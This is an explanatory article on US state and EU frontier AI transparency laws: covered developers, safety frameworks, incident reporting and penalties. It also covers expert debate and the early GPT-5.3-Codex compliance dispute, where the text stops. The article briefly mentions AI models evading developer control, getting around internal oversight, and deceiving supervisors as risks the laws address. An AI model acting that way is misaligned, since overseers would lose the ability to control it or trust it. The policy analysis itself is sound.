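# What Frontier AI Transparency Laws Change for Companies in Practice: The Assessments of Legal Experts

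## What the laws require and which companies they cover

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, disclose basic facts about each new model, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union imposes comparable duties through its much broader AI Act. The three state laws mostly require documents, but they also impose an important duty on the largest companies to follow the safety plans they publish. They do not require a model to meet a safety standard or receive official approval before release.

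### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was stricter. In 2024 its Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener aimed at models that took around 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, including the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the scheme. A developer whose model caused death, bodily harm or property damage would have faced a penalty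 of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His stated reason was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The blogger thezvi did not believe this explanation, and argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a more comprehensive bill would have been even less likely to be signed. He also argued that SB 1047's core requirements were modest: a developer had to have a safety policy, disclose it and keep to it.

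The core of SB 1047 survived the veto. Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report dealt with transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to put its recommendations into law. Amendments then narrowed the bill considerably. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public disclosure of the risks of internally used models with confidential summaries. The committee's analysis called the outcome "very light-touch". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *California Moves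 to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

SB 53 still covers only very large models and adds a test of company size, which is a little odd given the veto message. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised this objection, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. The Legislature responded in the Act's opening findings that smaller developers may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

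### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers companies that train frontier models, not those that only use them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The total includes computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or has started to, so a company can qualify before it has a model to release.

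The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose gross revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a common owner with it. A small laboratory controlled by a large corporation therefore counts as large, but an independent one with revenues of $400 million does not, however powerful its model.

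MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers the Act targets, and contrasts them with businesses that only use AI tools to deal with customers. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model has no obligations under SB 53. The law is less clear about a company that takes over a frontier model and trains it further. The same business groups asked for a clause ending the original developer's obligations once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model, but the final text doesn't include one.

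The thresholds may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the Act may later cover developers it doesn't cover today.

One more definition governs nearly everything a covered company must write. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

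- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property. As a result, many familiar complaints about AI fall outside the safety plans. The definition does not list biased decisions, and harm that chatbots do to one user at a time would seem to fail the single-incident test even if there were hundreds of victims.

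### The duties one by one

The central document is the frontier AI framework, a safety plan that only large frontier developers must have. They must write it, implement it, comply with it and publish it conspicuously on their websites. It must describe how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations for that risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), the response to incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

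The verb "approaches" means that the Act fixes the subjects a framework must cover and leaves the content to the company. For instance, a developer has to say how it defines a dangerous level of capability, but may set that level where it sees fit. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. However, a developer must follow its own framework, and failing to do so is itself a violation. It must review the framework at least once a year. It may also change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

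Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Developers may include all of this in a longer document such as a system card, which describes a model's testing and behaviour and which several companies already publish at launch. Companies also have some say in what counts as a "substantially modified" model, since the framework must describe how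 the developer decides this.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model that a company uses only internally therefore needs no transparency report, but large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

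Incident reports also go to Cal OES, and this duty again applies to every frontier developer. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event, most of which require that someone has already been harmed. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may report incidents too. The reports are not public, but from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

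The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. No frontier developer may prevent these employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. The ban is not expressly limited to the documents the Act requires, so it appears to cover interviews and blog posts too. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer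 may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a missing report is one violation or many. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the Act.

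### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its law in two steps, so descriptions written before the March 2026 amendment may be outdated. The Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment became law on 27 March 2026. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), dated 2 January, cautioned that the enacted text still defined covered developers by the cost of computing, a test that lawmakers had already agreed to replace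 with the $500 million revenue threshold.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk nearly word for word. Its requirements for a framework and a transparency report and its ban on false statements also closely follow California's, although New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The laws differ mainly in how they are administered and enforced. In New York, incident reports must reach a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, and the office can make rules, including ones that add reporting or publication requirements. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a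 disclosure statement that identifies its principal owners, which it must renew every two years. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act creates no right for private persons to sue over a breach, and the amended article contains no whistleblower section.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It too adopts California's definitions and most of its duties, and its penalties match New York's. It also requires an audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York had done. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to examine whether it has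 complied with the Act's framework and disclosure requirements, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no later date, so it appears to start with the Act. If so, for a year Illinois will require large developers to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require them to have. California's law already requires one, so the gap should matter little in practice.

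The table compares the main duties under the three state laws. "All" means every frontier developer, and "large" means large frontier developers only.

| Duty | Who owes it | California (SB 53), from 1 January 2026 | New York (RAISE Act), from 1 January 2027 | Illinois (SB 315), from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large | On the company's website | On the company's website | On the company's website, from 1 January 2028 |
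| Publish a transparency report | All; large developers add risk summaries | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large | To Cal OES, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | To the Financial Services office, every three months or on an agreed schedule | To the state emergency management agency, every three months or on an agreed schedule |
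| Report a critical safety incident | All | To Cal OES, within 15 days | To the Financial Services office, within 72 hours | To the emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | All | To an appropriate authority, within 24 hours | To an appropriate authority, within 24 hours | To an appropriate authority, within 24 hours |
| File a disclosure statement | Large | No such duty | To the Financial Services office, every two years | To the emergency management agency, every year |
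| Commission an independent audit | Large | No such duty | No such duty | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | Large | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates artificial intelligence across the whole economy and sets specific duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date, while providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, maintain a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Models are classed by default as having "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth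 of the American threshold. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack. The Act thus requires mitigation itself, whereas SB 53 requires a company only to describe its mitigations and then do what it has described. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

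Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It may request documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, far more than any fine under the state laws. It is hard to predict how readily the Office will use these powers. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office has named "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, and that other European bodies have called for strong enforcement. The AI Omnibus, a recent package of amendments that postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems,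 did not change the duties on general-purpose models or their enforcement date.

Some lawyers think the laws change little of substance, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards, and the statutes mainly make it unlawful to stop. Others think a company's duty to comply with its own framework is a real legal change, because it lets the state enforce what used to be a voluntary commitment. Others expect the laws mainly to add cost and paperwork through filings, deadlines and legal review, and doubt they will improve safety much.

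## The view that the laws mostly make existing practice compulsory

Much of the case that the laws change little rests on the text of SB 53. In the opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the Legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the writing and publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It also found that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or too thin to protect the public, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory. On this reading, the Act requires slower companies to do what the leading ones already did.

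AI companies had been publishing safety plans for about two years when Newsom signed the Act. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force at the signing, describes the plan as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In May 2024 leading AI companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish similar plans. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued new versions since April of that year. Google DeepMind released its new version a week before the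 Act became law.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events to June 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about the states as a group. In it, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compare nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul pledges and Anthropic's own proposal for legislation. All nine include a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and publication. The most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Caroli and Mehta attribute the resemblance to "coevolution", because many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups influenced the laws, the Code and the pledges. If they are right, the companies' earlier practice was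 never wholly independent of regulation.

Supporters of a bill have good reason to say that it mostly requires what companies already do, whatever it contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" in its analysis, but it had earlier defended a much stricter bill, evidently SB 1047, as matching "procedures these developers already claim to implement". SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The claim also fits poorly with the companies' behaviour. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53 and warned of duplicate reporting. The companies presumably saw a difference between publishing by choice and publishing under threat of a penalty.

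Analysts who accept that the Act mainly codifies existing practice disagree about whether that is a merit or a fault.

### A cheap way to gather evidence

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, considers this a merit. Its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous model behaviour, so technical rules written now would address hypothetical harms. It argues that a law that requires only disclosure and incident reports leaves companies room to experiment and gives legislators information to write better rules later. Several opponents of SB 1047 came to support SB 53 for similar reasons. Tran names the venture capitalist Martin Casado and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, among those who praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic.

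*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, makes the argument more fully. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates AI too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and his coauthors call the Act a critical first step and expect more law to follow. They think California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

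Some of these authors have ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen has moved to Cal OES. They know the subject unusually well but also have some stake in the law's approach.

Their argument depends on the evidence reaching people who make policy, and so far there is little sign of that. Cal OES does not have to produce its first annual report on incidents until 2027. The summaries of risk from internal use might be the most valuable documents, because outsiders have no other view of unreleased models. But the Act restricts them to staff who need to know and does not provide for including them in the annual report. New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring faster incident reporting, and Illinois also annual audits, without waiting for evidence from California. The Reason Foundation itself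 warns that the filings could become a formality unless Cal OES analyses them and shares what it finds.

### Disclosure without a safety standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. It mainly objects that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under the Act to reduce it, except through mitigations promised in the company's own framework. The group points out that a developer could say in its framework, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

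A more systematic criticism, Stanford Law School's January 2026 paper *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, compares the Act with ten principles from a set called the AI Life Cycle Core Principles and rates its coverage of each on a four-level scale. Two principles received a 0 (absent), five a 1 (vague) and three a 2 (partial), so none reached the top level.

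| Principle | Rating | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | No ban on deploying a dangerous model; no real-time monitoring |
| Security | 2 | No defined threat to protect against; no compulsory red teaming (staged attacks that look for weaknesses) |
| Accountability | 1 | No compulsory independent audit; no traceability |
| Governance | 1 | No dedicated regulator with binding authority |
| Transparency | 2 | Much disclosure, but no check that readers understand it |
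| Human-centred design | 1 | No required ability to shut a model down |
| Data stewardship | 0 | Nothing on the origin, ownership or quality of training data |
| Reliability | 1 | No continuous validation of models or required tests of guardrails |
| Explainability | 0 | No duty to explain or examine how a model reaches its outputs |
| Cooperation | 2 | Incident reports allow some sharing, but no duty to join an information-sharing body |

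The analysis concludes that the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions". It adds that SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance, but that its provisions in those areas were rejected in California's political process.

The ratings themselves deserve less weight than the gaps. In August 2025 the same school had published Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), the unedited output of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, which scored an earlier draft of SB 53 from 0 to 5. The formula was:

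Score = 5 × (0.40 × obligations + 0.30 × enforcement + 0.20 × match with the principle's definition + 0.10 × keywords)

The draft received full marks for safety, transparency and accountability. It still required independent audits, and their removal explains part of the later fall in the accountability score. But the draft, like the final Act, had no ban on releasing dangerous models, and it still scored 5 out of 5 for safety. The formula gives the most weight to obligations that use words such as "shall", so a duty to publish a safety protocol can apparently count as much as a duty to make a model safe. The January analysis checked for particular safeguards and found few. It also lowered the Act's score for omitting rules on training data, which have little to do with the catastrophic risks the Act addresses. However, the main gaps can be checked against the statute, and it is undisputed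 that the Act has no deployment ban, audit requirement or dedicated regulator.

### How demanding the voluntary frameworks were

If the laws make existing practice compulsory, their value depends on how good that practice was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of all twelve companies that had kept their Seoul pledge to publish one. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm commitment than for a phrase such as "we may consider", and two others reviewed the scores.

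| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
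| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The frameworks were weakest in basic areas. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already thought of. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

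These grades are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious for such a young field, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The ranking also depends on what is measured. Meta finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but well behind it in AI Lab Watch's assessment, which covered a wider range of safety practices. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

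Even if SB 53 codifies existing practice, it does not codify the best existing practice. A company that adopted the best provision any competitor already had on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, and this result does not depend on comparisons with aviation. California could have required something close to that, and at least one company would already have been meeting each requirement. Instead, the Act requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach "industry-consensus best practices", and only encourages disclosures that match or exceed such practices.

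### What the companies published to comply

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed the bill's requirements: safety frameworks, transparency reports, reports to the state on incidents and internal use, whistleblower protections, and penalties for broken commitments. It cited only frameworks and system cards as examples of what companies already did, so one would expect the other requirements to bring the largest changes. But the law firm ZwillGen warned that the Act "may require an overhaul" even of developers' existing transparency and risk management policies.

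Anthropic's own documents show no overhaul of its practices. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). This Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic described much of it as "an evolution of practices" that it had followed for years, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Stelling and colleagues knew of both documents and graded the voluntary one because they considered it more comprehensive. The compulsory document therefore appears to contain less than Anthropic had already published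 voluntarily.

OpenAI also keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The older document applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, while the new one covers only models that meet the legal definitions.

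The new framework is most specific about governance. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates, and material changes go to a board committee. As SB 53 requires, the company promises to reassess the framework every year and to publish a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had criticised the voluntary frameworks for lacking such explanations. The new framework also describes how OpenAI detects a possible safety incident, investigates it and decides whether it must tell the authorities. But the details of how the company decides to release a model are only in an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

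The Act requires more than the voluntary system did for models used internally. Companies published system cards when they launched a model, so they had no occasion to publish one for a model that stayed inside the company. The framework must now cover such models too, including the risk that one of them gets around the company's oversight, and Cal OES receives confidential summaries. OpenAI's public text on the subject is brief. OpenAI applies its assessment process to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models in internal use that might circumvent oversight, but it does not explain which cases. Any real gain probably lies in the confidential summaries.

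It is hard to tell how much of this is new conduct rather than a new description of old conduct. OpenAI may have had its incident plan for years. Some of the framework's content also comes from EU rather than Californian rules. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the EU Code treats as a systemic risk and SB 53 does not mention. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, but the institute judged that the documents still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

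The Act demanded a larger change from xAI. Stelling and colleagues found that a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. xAI also released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put Grok 4 above 10^26 operations. If they are right, a similar release today without a transparency report would break California law. xAI is a significant exception because Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that only about five to eight companies fall under the Act. Practice also lagged on whistleblower protection. Tran recalls that OpenAI faced a backlash in 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising the company.

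### What a company can no longer withdraw

The usual reply to the claim that SB 53 only codifies existing practice is that companies can no longer withdraw documents that used to be voluntary. Anthropic argued that, without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Three months later, it wrote that under the law these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

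A large developer can no longer take its framework down or omit one of the ten subjects, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. But it can still weaken the contents, and the Act sets no test for whether the justification is a good one. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, even at the expense of public safety. The publication requirement matters because several companies had weakened earlier frameworks without clear explanation, but its effect depends on somebody reading the justification and objecting.

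It also applies only to the compliance document. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a self-described "voluntary framework" centred on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with provision for outside review. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse part of the change. Because the company has designated a different document as its SB 53 framework, it could apparently rewrite this one without giving California any justification. A company that keeps its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy can therefore still withdraw them, though separating the two documents carries some legal risk. Davis Polk, a law firm, warns that the Act is "not just a disclosure-based regime", because developers must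 comply with whatever their published framework describes.

The American statutes also leave out a commitment that METR lists among the common elements of the voluntary frameworks, which is to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate safeguards do. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they review risks when deciding on a release, but does not require them to promise ever to hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS argues from this case that such restraint still depends on the developer's goodwill, since no authority could have compelled the decision. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of high-risk models, but lawmakers removed the provision. Since August 2026, by contrast, the EU's AI Office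 has been able to restrict or withdraw a model, so the claim that the law merely codifies existing practice fits the EU much less well than California.

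## The view that published safety plans become enforceable promises

Before 2026, no American AI law penalised a developer for breaking its own safety plan. A company that did so could expect criticism, and perhaps a complaint under general consumer law. People who regard SB 53 as a real legal change usually start from the fact that the state can now seek a penalty if a company breaks its promise, although the company still decides what to promise. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that developers would have to answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties".

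### How a plan becomes a legal duty

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. Because of the words "comply with," the company has a duty to do what its own document describes. The section on penalties covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" as well as one that publishes nothing.

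A company can drop a commitment by changing its framework, but the Act doesn't make clear which version binds the company during the 30 days it has to publish and justify a material change. A developer might drop a safeguard on Monday, release a model without it on Tuesday, and publish the new framework and its reasons four weeks later. The developer could argue that the new version already applied at the time of release, while the attorney general could argue that the published version still did.

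The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management, which gives the state a second ground for a case. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with," the framework. The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. A company that ignores its framework breaks the duty to comply, and if it claims in a system card that it followed the framework, it may also break the ban on false statements.

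Law firms' first alerts gave uneven attention to a company's duty to follow its own framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) stated the duty in full and listed failure to follow the framework among the grounds for a penalty. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) described a requirement to develop and publish a framework, and a general penalty for breaching the Act. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues) summarised the duty as writing, implementing and publishing a framework. A client who read only the shorter summaries could easily have missed that the company would be legally bound to follow what it published.

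### What the attorney general would have to prove

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, so private plaintiffs have to rely on other laws. To show that a company broke its framework, the state would have to establish four things:

1. The company is a large frontier developer, and the model in question is a frontier model.
2. The document is the company's frontier AI framework under the Act, and not some other safety policy.
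3. The framework committed the company to a particular step in the circumstances that arose.
4. The company did not take that step.

The Act does not require proof that anybody suffered harm, that the company meant to break its word, or that the missing step would have made the model safer. The severity of the violation affects only the size of the penalty. The fourth point depends on evidence mostly inside the company. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the Act holds companies to their commitments, but objects that it gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them.

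In a false-statement case, the state would instead have to show that a statement on one of the covered subjects was materially false or misleading. The company could then invoke the exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable for a company in its position. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, though a defendant usually has to prove any exception it relies on.

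The exception applies to statements, not conduct. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may have a defence if the state accuses it of misdescribing its compliance. The Act's text provides no such defence if the state accuses it of failing to comply. This difference matters greatly in the first public allegation of a breach.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused the company of breaking SB 53. The group alleged that OpenAI's safety plan required special safeguards for a model this capable at hacking, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

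OpenAI itself had classified the model as dangerous enough to need extra protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called it the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its plan. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks. On one, which simulates attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but applied the classification as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

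The disputed words are in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes the risk from each dangerous capability and lists safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the table requires High-standard safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it. The requirement applies to wide use inside OpenAI, so the dispute was not mainly about protecting the public from hackers who might misuse the model.

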